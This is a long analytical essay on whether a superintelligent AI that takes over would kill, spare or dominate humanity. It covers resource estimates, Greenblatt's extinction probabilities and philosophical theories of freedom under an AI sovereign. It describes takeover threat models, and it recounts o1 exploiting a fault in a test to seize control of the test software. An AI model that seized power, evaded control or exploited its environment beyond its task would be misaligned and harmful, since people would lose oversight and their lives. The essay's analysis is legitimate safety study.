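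The amount of sunlight lost depends on the engineering. If the collectors orbited at about the Earth's distance and left a permanent gap along its entire path, they would lose about 1 part in 23,000 of the Sun's light, equivalent to $7 million of Arnault's money. Moving them aside as the Earth passed would lose far less. Keeping only human bodies running would take even less energy. A body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, equivalent to a thirtieth of a cent for Arnault. (Growing food on farms takes much more.) An AI that wanted people alive could therefore sustain them with far less energy than the Sun provides, but having plenty of energy gives an AI no reason to do so if it doesn't want to.

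### Death as a side effect

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares describes several ways that people could die under an indifferent AI in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). One is losing the Sun, and another is that the AI could burn plants and animals for fuel. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning the living things on a square metre of land gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. At that rate, burning everything alive on the planet would give as much energy as Earth gets from ten days of sunlight. The Sun gives off that much in less than half a thousandth of a second. The AI could still use the forests as well as the Sun, and it would burn the forests as long as they gave more energy than it took to collect them.

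The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks rapid industrial growth would probably wreck the climate well before a Dyson sphere mattered. Waste heat alone could do it. If machines on Earth gave off heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, the average temperature would rise by about 7°C. That much heat is more than 600 times the energy humanity uses now, but an industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach it in under ten years.

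Soares also thinks an AI worried about a rival superintelligence might find it easier to kill people than to police them. Usefulness wouldn't protect people for long. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of the horses left are alive because people like them.

Soares summed up the main argument on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Some critics accept this. In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a version of Yudkowsky's essay posted on the LessWrong forum, one reader calls it obvious that superintelligences that don't care about people wouldn't spare them any sunlight, but wants to know what would happen if they cared a little.

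### Could people pay for their sunlight?

People might survive even if the sovereign didn't care about them, provided they had something to sell. Since David Ricardo, economists have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

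But the example assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but it would gain more from conquest if seizing Sylvania's fields and farming them with its own machines saved ten. Similarly, for trade to protect people, they would have to turn the Earth's sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

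*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* is more hopeful. In its model, a patient AI that has trapped humanity and cares nothing for people still leaves them part of what they produce, because ruining them would leave it less to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might compensate people in advance, since they could threaten to produce only enough to stay alive. The paper concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish it nor escape it.

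Like the feudal lord's restraint towards his serfs, this protects people only while the AI needs their work. It might need human technicians for some years after a takeover, but people couldn't rely on that need lasting a thousand years.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Christiano's main reply to Soares is that an AI would need to care about humans only slightly to spare them. He estimates that killing them would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI's growth, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable, and he guesses the delay would be about a month. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they're fairly sure don't exist. Humans are also the only known highly intelligent species, and they care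 slightly about much weaker creatures.

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, which gives concern for people more chances to arise. Suppose an AI has 100 preferences, each with an independent 1% chance of including some concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation applies to a preference for humiliating weaker beings, but Christiano thinks spite is less likely than kindness because an AI gains little from being spiteful during training.

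Yudkowsky and Soares address this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way. They expect that most slightly human-like preferences would not give people even a slightly nice future. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build its own improved version of them instead of looking after the humans who already exist. An AI that liked being thanked might be satisfied with billions of crude simulated people thanking it all day, just as a child who wants a puppy may be satisfied with a toy one.

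Christiano finds this too pessimistic. People trying to help an animal usually try something else if it clearly hates what they're doing, even without a complete theory of animal welfare. An AI with this ordinary kindness would notice that people objected to being replaced. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep existing people alive but warp them into something it preferred.

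Christiano is right that avoiding murder doesn't require a subtle understanding of what people want. But his argument relies heavily on the example of humans, who became kind by living among one another, often among equals who could return a favour. An AI trained to satisfy graders might develop similar kindness or only learn to imitate it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His estimates assume that an AI takeover has already succeeded. "Death" includes changing people against their will so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying. "Extinction" means that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years.

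He starts with industrial expansion. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would require well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually use. The AIs might do this by moving people into shelters while industry destroyed the environment outside. Preserving the Earth itself would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

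Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else rewarded them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month mattered a great deal to them. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any of them that slowed down would lose a large share of the resources. Or they might never get round to it, as people and organisations rarely act on their least important goals. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore

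0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly 70%. He raises this a little because the AIs might have a strong motive (he gives this a 30% chance) or might not want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Takeover itself could also kill people. A weak AI might release a virus to stop humans from fighting back, or a failed attempt by one AI might kill millions before another succeeded. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Finally, the AIs might want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

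Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, around 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity.

The result depends mostly on the first probability. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepts the general argument but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason. The commenter puts about 1% on preferences from training, because training good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. The table shows how much such changes matter, using a simplified version of Greenblatt's estimate in which expansion kills everyone whenever there is no motive to spare them, and the three causes of extinction are independent. If *m* is the chance of a motive, *t* the chance of extinction from takeover and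 *h* the chance of extinction from hostile preferences, the total chance of extinction is

1 − *m*(1 − *t*)(1 − *h*).

| Change to the estimate | *m* | *t* | *h* | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Takeover is twice as dangerous | 85% | 10% | 4% | 27% |
| Hostile preferences are twice as dangerous | 85% | 5% | 8% | 26% |
| A motive is as likely as not | 50% | 5% | 4% | 54% |
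| The commenter's upper figure | 15% | 5% | 4% | 86% |
| The commenter's lower figure | 10% | 5% | 4% | 91% |

Doubling either of the other dangers adds about four percentage points to the risk, while using the commenter's figures roughly quadruples it. Two people could agree about how many resources it would take to spare humanity, how deadly takeovers are and how likely spite is, and still disagree about whether humanity would probably survive.

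Greenblatt was slightly more pessimistic later, in comments on the LessWrong version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He gives a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He also raises the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%. Much of his remaining optimism comes from the possibility of outsiders compensating the AIs, to which he gives about a 75% chance under certain conditions. If we count only the 35% chance that the AIs care for their own reasons, the formula above gives a 68% chance of extinction.

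### A billionth of the universe

Even a billionth of the resources within reach might matter to an AI. According to Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so a billionth is four galaxies. One reader of Greenblatt's notes points out that an AI could prefer people to be alive, all else being equal, and still prefer the galaxies to keeping them alive. Similarly, somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples.

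The expansion of the universe gradually carries galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts later gets fewer of them. A rough calculation shows how much a delay could matter. Suppose 4 billion galaxies are within reach, each with 100 billion stars, and the AI loses one part in 5 billion of these resources for each year it waits. It would then lose 80 billion stars in a year and nearly 7 billion in a month, almost one for every person alive.

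The commenter who gave the 10–15% figure imagines an AI that counts killing a person as a loss of 1 unit and a star at its own disposal as a gain of 1,000, and expects it to slow its expansion to avoid killing people. But for this AI, killing all 8 billion people would be only as bad as losing 8 million stars, which is how many it would lose by waiting 53 minutes on the figures above. To accept a month's delay, it would have to count each killing as a loss of more than 800 units, or over 80% of a star's value.

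Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI devotes some fraction of its resources to people, however much those resources could achieve elsewhere. People often care in this way. For example, few would wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more empty galaxy, even though the galaxy contains vastly more material. His critics suspect that this is because humans reason poorly about large numbers, a flaw that a superintelligence would have no reason to share.

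This is a serious gap in the argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so would take only a small share of its resources. The smallness of that share helps people only if the AI decides how much to give them in proportion to what it has. An AI that cares about how it treats whoever is already there, and not just about how much it ends up with, might decide that way. An AI that adds up value across the universe would have to care about people a great deal to spare them.

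### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, a contributor to LessWrong, objects that an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. If AIs began heating the oceans, people would fight back desperately, and either people would stop the AIs early or the AIs would exterminate them to end the resistance. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths in a pandemic fairly low until they run out of beds and drugs, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

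Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which AI never takes over. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if the takeover cases are exactly the first two outcomes and the second kills half of all people on average, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%.

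The objection applies mainly to the struggle for power. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI could build up control slowly without giving people a clear moment to resist. A reader replies that coup leaders want a population to govern, while an AI might not. But once a global sovereign is secure, people can't resist strongly enough to make extermination necessary. The sovereign could easily move them into shelters, so if it cared about them a little, it might spare nearly everyone who had survived its rise.

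### Comfortable but powerless

Nesov thinks the current race to build advanced AI will most likely end with people surviving comfortably but permanently losing almost all influence over the future. People treat farm animals badly because they want meat, eggs and milk from them, and they drive wild species to extinction mainly when protecting them is difficult or expensive. A mature superintelligence, by contrast, would want nothing from people and could look after them with a tiny fraction of its resources. It could use those resources with superhuman skill, so even that fraction might provide excellent medicine and very long lives.

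Nesov accepts that this requires some concern for humanity. He suggests that training on human writing could provide it, since most people wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and carried no risk. In response to Yudkowsky's comparison, he argues that it makes sense for a billionaire to refuse one stranger $77 because he can't afford to help everyone who needs it. An AI would have only one humanity to save, and humanity would be an unusually prominent cause because it created the AI.

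One reader's objection that this balance is very fragile seems overstated. The reader argues that an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die, and one that valued them slightly more would share real power with them. But if keeping people alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources and giving them a real share of power takes a hundredth, the amount the AI is willing to devote to people could vary ten-million-fold without changing the outcome. Another reader points to how people have treated indigenous populations and endangered species. This is a better objection, because the AI would have learned from people.

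Humanity could also survive even if everyone now alive died. Nesov acknowledges that a particularly stingy AI could let everybody die and later recreate humanity from stored genetic data and internet records.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if somebody else wanted it to. For example, it might keep some humans, or scans of their brains, to sell to aliens it expected to meet. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks any civilisation receiving it to treat an AI more favourably if the AI has treated its creators well. The AI would then have a practical reason to look after people before it met any aliens.

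Some writers extend this to parties that can never meet or communicate, an idea called acausal trade. Each party predicts what the other would do and keeps its side of a bargain because it expects the other to do the same. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a trade between possible worlds where humans solved alignment and worlds where AI took over. Humans who solved alignment could simulate AIs that believed they had just taken over, and reward the ones that spared their creators. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might therefore spare people. An AI that wanted mainly to survive would be especially easy to persuade, because it would lose little by sparing one planet and might lose everything if somebody switched off the simulation.

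However, the payments might not get people what they want. Other distant parties could offer more for the Earth's raw materials, or for frozen brain scans to study. Sparing people would also set the AI back most early on, while its industry was expanding, when it might not yet be able to predict distant civilisations well enough to trade with them. Greenblatt relies on such trade for much of his estimate, while his commenter gives all the routes involving aliens only 5–10%. It's hard to say who is closer, because there is no evidence that aliens exist, let alone that they would pay for humans.

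### A sovereign that wants little

People might also survive if the sovereign stopped growing before it needed their sunlight. An AI that was satisfied with a few gigawatts could run in a desert without disturbing anyone. Yudkowsky doubts that such an AI would end up in charge. If a company's AI escaped and settled for running on a small solar panel in the woods, the company would consider it a failure and build another, because customers pay for systems that persist with hard problems.

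His example is a 2024 test that required OpenAI's o1 model to break into a program and retrieve a secret. A fault in the test stopped the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a second fault that gave it control over the test's software, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret. Training on difficult questions had taught it to try another approach when one failed. The model's behavior shows persistence in completing a task, which isn't the same as a drive to acquire unlimited resources.

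Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, and that an AI with a hundred different goals probably has at least one that more energy would always help. The second argument is harder to answer, because a sovereign could satisfy 99 of its goals and still build the Dyson sphere for the hundredth. But his point about companies building ever more ambitious AIs applies only until an AI takes power. A modest sovereign that prevented anyone from building a rival could protect people from more ambitious AIs for as long as it lasted, though a modest AI is also less likely to become the sovereign.

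Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive, although they explain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book's title doesn't claim certainty. Their case is strong for a sovereign that is strictly indifferent and keeps expanding, because it would eventually want the land or energy that people need to live. People would survive only if it cared about them at least a little, had some other reason to spare them, or didn't want to expand that far. Developers might be able to influence how much an AI cares about people and how much it wants, but only before it takes power.

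## How should total control and indifference be judged?

People living under a global sovereign would usually be much better off ignored than controlled. But freedom, quality of life and the long-term future are separate matters, and total control and indifference compare differently on each.

### Two ideas of freedom

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, contrasts two ideas of freedom. The more familiar is what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, the ability to "act unobstructed by others". By this standard, people under an indifferent sovereign would be free apart from a few bans, such as the one on building a rival AI, while people under a totalitarian ruler would hardly be free at all.

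The other idea, republican liberty, is the absence of domination. Hamilton's example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave still takes care not to annoy the master, who could start interfering tomorrow. For Philip Pettit, the master's power to interfere at will already makes the slave unfree. Pettit compares a person's options to doors. Even if every door is open, the person isn't free while a doorkeeper could shut one and lose little or nothing by it.

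An indifferent sovereign would dominate people even if it never interfered with them. Its power would be arbitrary even if it acted only when its calculations required it to. Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing forces whoever holds it to track the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them, so a perfectly predictable power can be arbitrary. An AI that always floods a valley when it needs the electricity dominates the people living there as much as one that decides by tossing a coin.

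Republican liberty also permits considerable interference. Pettit notes that an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drink. Citizens of a democracy with high taxes and strict building rules can be free, provided they can effectively challenge those policies. A sovereign with total control leaves people unfree even if it never taxes them.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think negative liberty can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without a second idea of freedom. On their view, a powerful master reduces a person's freedom in proportion to the risk that the master will obstruct them later. If an indifferent sovereign has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of clearing the district where someone lives, the risk over 70 years is about 7%. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the risk over 70 years is less than 1 in 10,000, and Carter and Kramer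 could say that the person has lost very little freedom. Pettit would say the person is dominated in both cases. The disagreement matters more for indifference than for total control, because both sides agree that the subjects of a police state are unfree.

### A kind master

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers that had gained control might keep us as pets. Many AI researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we would not be free even under a friendly superintelligence, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

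Sparrow considers several ways that a friendly AI might avoid dominating people. It could interfere only when doing so was good for them, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It could ask people what they wanted and then carry out their wishes, which is closer to what a good government does. But in a free society, citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult them only because it chose to.

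Finally, engineers might guarantee that the AI never wanted to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would still depend on what the AI wanted, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *couldn't* act against their interests, presumably because its design stopped it from ever wanting to. Sparrow doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that a fixed idea of human interests might turn out to be wrong.

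Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer. People could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and they would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them. Under an indifferent sovereign, people would be just as dependent, but pandering would be useless and the sovereign would not notice when they were ill.

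Sparrow's argument shows convincingly that kindness is no substitute for freedom, but it is less convincing as a case for refusing to give up freedom in exchange for what a friendly AI could offer. Sparrow accepts that we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, and a parent whose child had an incurable cancer might think they were in such circumstances. Sparrow recommends reconsidering whether to do AI research at all if it might produce a superintelligence. Whether that is right depends on how much freedom is worth compared with everything a friendly AI could offer.

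### Six tests of authority

Even a superintelligence with limited powers has trouble with all six of the tests that Rost (2026) draws from political theory and AI safety research in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost examines an AI with authority over one defined area, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

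| Test | What it requires | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The AI acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
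| Resilience | Everything else keeps working if the AI fails | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | The AI must explain itself and face sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the AI or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix |

A structural failure comes from the gap in ability between the AI and humans, so it would remain however engineers built the AI. Several AIs checking one another might remove the single point of failure, and an independent court might keep the AI within its mandate. But Rost thinks no institution could repair the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. Publishing an AI's reasoning doesn't let citizens judge it if no human can follow it. The usual remedy for domination by officials is to replace them or limit their powers, but this doesn't work when the domination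 comes from a permanent difference in ability.

The tests also stop working as separate safeguards. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. These checks require somebody who can judge whether the bank is doing well. If nobody can judge a superintelligence, citizens can no longer assess its reasons, hold it to account or contest its decisions.

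One may object that Rost predetermined the result by taking tests from democratic theory and applying them to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, and that it is useful to know which failures people could repair. This is a fair defence, though it doesn't show that the tests suit every kind of authority. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reject several of them.

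A global sovereign would do worse than Rost's limited AI. It would fail the corrigibility test by definition, because nobody could shut it down. An indifferent sovereign would appear to do well on subsidiarity, since it would leave schools, taxes and criminal law to people, but nothing would force it to keep doing so. A totalitarian ruler would fail every test, even if people could easily understand its abilities.

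### Safe, supplied and powerless

Some people in the AI industry expect, or even want, humanity to give up control deliberately. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that many people there considered such a "handover" one of the better outcomes.

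Teslo complains that the supposedly happy version offers people so little. They would be comfortable, but they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going, and it is hard to see what democracy would mean. Machines would do the work, and nobody has a satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could establish that. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports that she also worries a permanent transfer of control would bind later generations.

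That last point is a serious problem even for a widely supported handover. If 90% of the world voted for one, it would begin with more consent than any existing government has. A century later most of the voters would be dead, and their grandchildren could not repeal the decision.

It is unclear how many people want this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure is one person's impression, not a survey result, and Amodei rejected the suggestion that he or Anthropic supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but have no better plan. Apart from not building superintelligence, he considers the alternatives he has seen either worse or too unstable to last.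 Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned *Time* readers in December that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

Teslo writes about an AI that looks after people. Under an indifferent sovereign, people would be just as politically powerless but would not have that support. They would probably have more work to do, since nobody would do it for them, so anyone who thinks being needed is an important part of a good life might prefer the indifferent sovereign.

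### Is it really domination?

One reply to Sparrow is that only something with a will can dominate people. An earthquake can destroy a city, for example, but it doesn't dominate the people who live there. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no wills or intentions. They also argue that algorithms apply rules without an official's discretion and can't become harsher because of hunger. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may pass on the will of whoever made it, in which case people need power over its makers.

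This exception covers every human-directed sovereign. The argument is stronger for an autonomous sovereign with very fixed habits, but that sovereign would still plan, weigh alternatives and respond to resistance, which an earthquake can't do. Even if these abilities don't amount to a will, they give the people in its way the same reasons for fear as a will would.

A narrower version of the reply is that an AI can't dominate people if it could never turn on them. Sparrow wonders whether an AI with permanently limited desires would be an agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that most people can't want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. An AI that could never want to hurt people might therefore be possible, and its subjects might be free. This defense doesn't cover an indifferent sovereign, which could start harming people as soon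 as they got in its way, without any change in its desires.

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who wishes that such a God existed must therefore reject some part of the argument. Many religious people wish for this, and they don't seem confused. Perhaps they think that being dominated by God would be worth it, but then domination is only one bad thing to weigh against others. The comparison is weaker in practice, because engineers would have to make an AI good and then check that they had succeeded, whereas philosophers can define God as perfectly good.

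Another reply is that every government dominates people to some extent. Rost discusses the European Commission, an unelected body that makes rules for hundreds of millions of people. National governments, the European Parliament and the courts can check it, but critics still find some domination because voters have so little influence over what it does. If even this counts as domination, then domination is a matter of degree and can't be enough on its own to condemn a ruler.

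But the difference in degree is very large. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European law on the right to collective action, and the European Commission withdrew it. The Commission said it did so because member governments didn't support the law, not because it agreed with the parliaments, so the case shows limited popular control at most. Still, the Commission could not have kept its power by force, whereas no number of parliaments could make a global sovereign withdraw anything.

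The philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers a more direct defence of rule by a superior. It holds that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People who don't understand medicine can reasonably follow a doctor's orders if the doctor's patients tend to recover. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI, but doubts that people could judge a superintelligence's record. They would need to know how things would have gone without its rule, and it could influence the statistics they used.

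Raz's test depends on the effect of obeying a ruler, not on the ruler's motives, so an indifferent sovereign might still have legitimate authority on a particular subject. If it banned nuclear missiles only to protect its data centres, obeying the ban would also help people avoid nuclear war, which they already have reason to do. An order to leave a valley that the sovereign wanted for itself would not have this justification.

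### The people alive under it

A ruler's purpose affects people's welfare more than how much it controls them. A ruler who directs every hour of people's lives could make those lives long, healthy and fairly pleasant, or could torture them. An indifferent sovereign would leave people with roughly the lives they could make for themselves, including the diseases they couldn't cure, unless it needed the resources they lived on. Most people would rank being neglected in comfort below being ruled kindly, but far above being ruled by terror.

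This ranking depends partly on what welfare is. If welfare is feeling good, a ruler who drugs everyone into contentment has served them very well. If it is getting what one wants, people who wanted to govern themselves have lost something, even if they are too contented to notice. Care and control can also conflict in less extreme cases, since a ruler who abolished alcohol might add years to people's lives while making some of them miserable.

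The worst possible outcomes are far worse than anything in history. At its peak, the Soviet Gulag held about 2.5 million prisoners. Had it stayed that full for 25 years, it would have inflicted 62.5 million years of imprisonment. A sovereign that put 8 billion people in the same conditions would exceed that total in three days. Past regimes could torture a victim only until the victim died, but a superintelligent sovereign could keep its victims alive and torture them for centuries. If human minds can run as software and can suffer in that form, it could also copy them. Some researchers call the danger of suffering on this scale an s-risk, short for suffering risk.

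Human rulers are the more obvious source of great suffering, because some people want others to suffer. An indifferent AI wouldn't want that, but it could still cause a great deal of suffering if suffering beings were useful to it, much as factory farmers keep hens in cages without wishing them harm. If it wanted nothing from people, it would have no reason to keep them in such conditions.

A rough calculation shows how the worst case affects the comparison. Let a good life count as 10, a neglected life as 5 and death as 0. A human ruler has a 95% chance of giving everyone good lives and a 5% chance of tormenting them, and a life of torment counts as −*X*. An indifferent AI is equally likely to let everyone live and to let everyone die. The expected scores are

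- human ruler: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05*X* = 9.5 − 0.05*X*
- indifferent AI: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

The human ruler does better if *X* is less than 140, meaning that a tormented life is less than 14 times as bad as a good life is good. The probabilities are made up, and counting death as zero ignores people's wish to go on living. But the example shows why someone who thinks the worst lives are much worse than the best lives are good could prefer rule by a machine that might let everyone die to rule by a human who would probably be generous.

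### The long-term future

Bostrom and Toby Ord judge outcomes over a much longer period. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions can include futures in which billions of people survive.

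Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all the good lives and achievements that might have followed. If humanity could last for millions of years or spread to other stars, the second loss could be far larger than the first. A permanent dystopia may spare everyone alive, but it causes most of the second loss, which is why these futures are grouped with extinction.

Ord divides permanent dystopias into three kinds according to who wants them:

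| Kind | Who wants it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undesired | Almost nobody | Competition traps everyone in a miserable way of life |
| Enforced | A small group | A worldwide police state |
| Desired | Most people | Everyone adopts a mistaken ideal and makes it permanent |

Total control by a human ruler is usually an enforced dystopia. If the ruler could redesign people to love the regime, it would become a desired dystopia, which would be more stable but no better. Indifference is harder to classify. It would be an undesired dystopia if people resented being confined to one planet. After a few generations, though, they might not mind at all, and their comfortable confinement could become a desired dystopia, although they would reject that label.

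On the figures used earlier, a sovereign that left people only the sunlight that falls on the Earth would leave them a fraction of the light of one star out of 400 billion billion. In Bostrom's terms, this might be an existential catastrophe even if everybody on Earth lived to 120 and died happy.

Many people find this conclusion absurd. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and if nobody ever lives in a distant galaxy, nobody is there to be worse off. On their view, an indifferent sovereign that left the Earth alone might do little harm. Bostrom and Ord could reply that the same reasoning makes it hard to explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved. This is an old disagreement that facts about AI are unlikely to settle.

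Such rule is so bad by this standard because it is permanent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives early lock-in as an example of something that could prevent later generations from producing a mostly great future, even if most of them wanted to. It also notes that people with very different worldviews already agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but says this isn't a convincing reason to expect them to converge on the right values.

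### How many people should hold power?

If anyone shapes the long-term future, it matters how many people do. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses several simple models to estimate the best number of "powerholders" for reaching a nearly ideal future, assuming they differ from one another as much as people picked at random.

The main model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with diverse and flourishing beings, and would devote most of what they have to it. "Rivals" want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers" would be satisfied with a pleasant Milky Way and don't much care what happens further out. After the powerholders have divided up space, the share of the possible value that they achieve is

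*B* ÷ (*B* + *R*),

where *B* is the number of bodhisattvas and *R* the number of rivals. If there are none of either, the model gives no value.

Let a fraction *p* of people be bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* be rivals. With *N* powerholders, the expected share is the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva or a rival, multiplied by the bodhisattvas' average share of the two groups:

[1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*] × *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

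A fourth type, the "destroyer", would ruin everything if able to, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroyed the universe. The table uses one of Forethought's examples, in which 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The last column is based on the further assumption that 1 person in a million is a destroyer and that a single destroyer reduces the value to zero.

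| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Increasing the number of rulers from one to 10,000 makes the expected value more than 4,000 times greater. Including more people beyond that adds little value, and it does harm if one destructive person could wreck the universe, which Forethought considers rather unlikely.

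Having more powerholders also makes it easier to fund things that all of them value slightly. Suppose each powerholder mostly wants monuments to themselves, but values a unit of spending on some shared good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on monuments. If *N* of them each give up one unit for the shared good, each loses 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. If *m* is one thousandth, a thousand powerholders would make the deal, while a single ruler with the same values would only ever build monuments.

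The last benefit is that powerholders can challenge one another's values. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one. People with unusual values might also notice something important that everyone else had missed, so it is useful to have up to about 10,000 powerholders.

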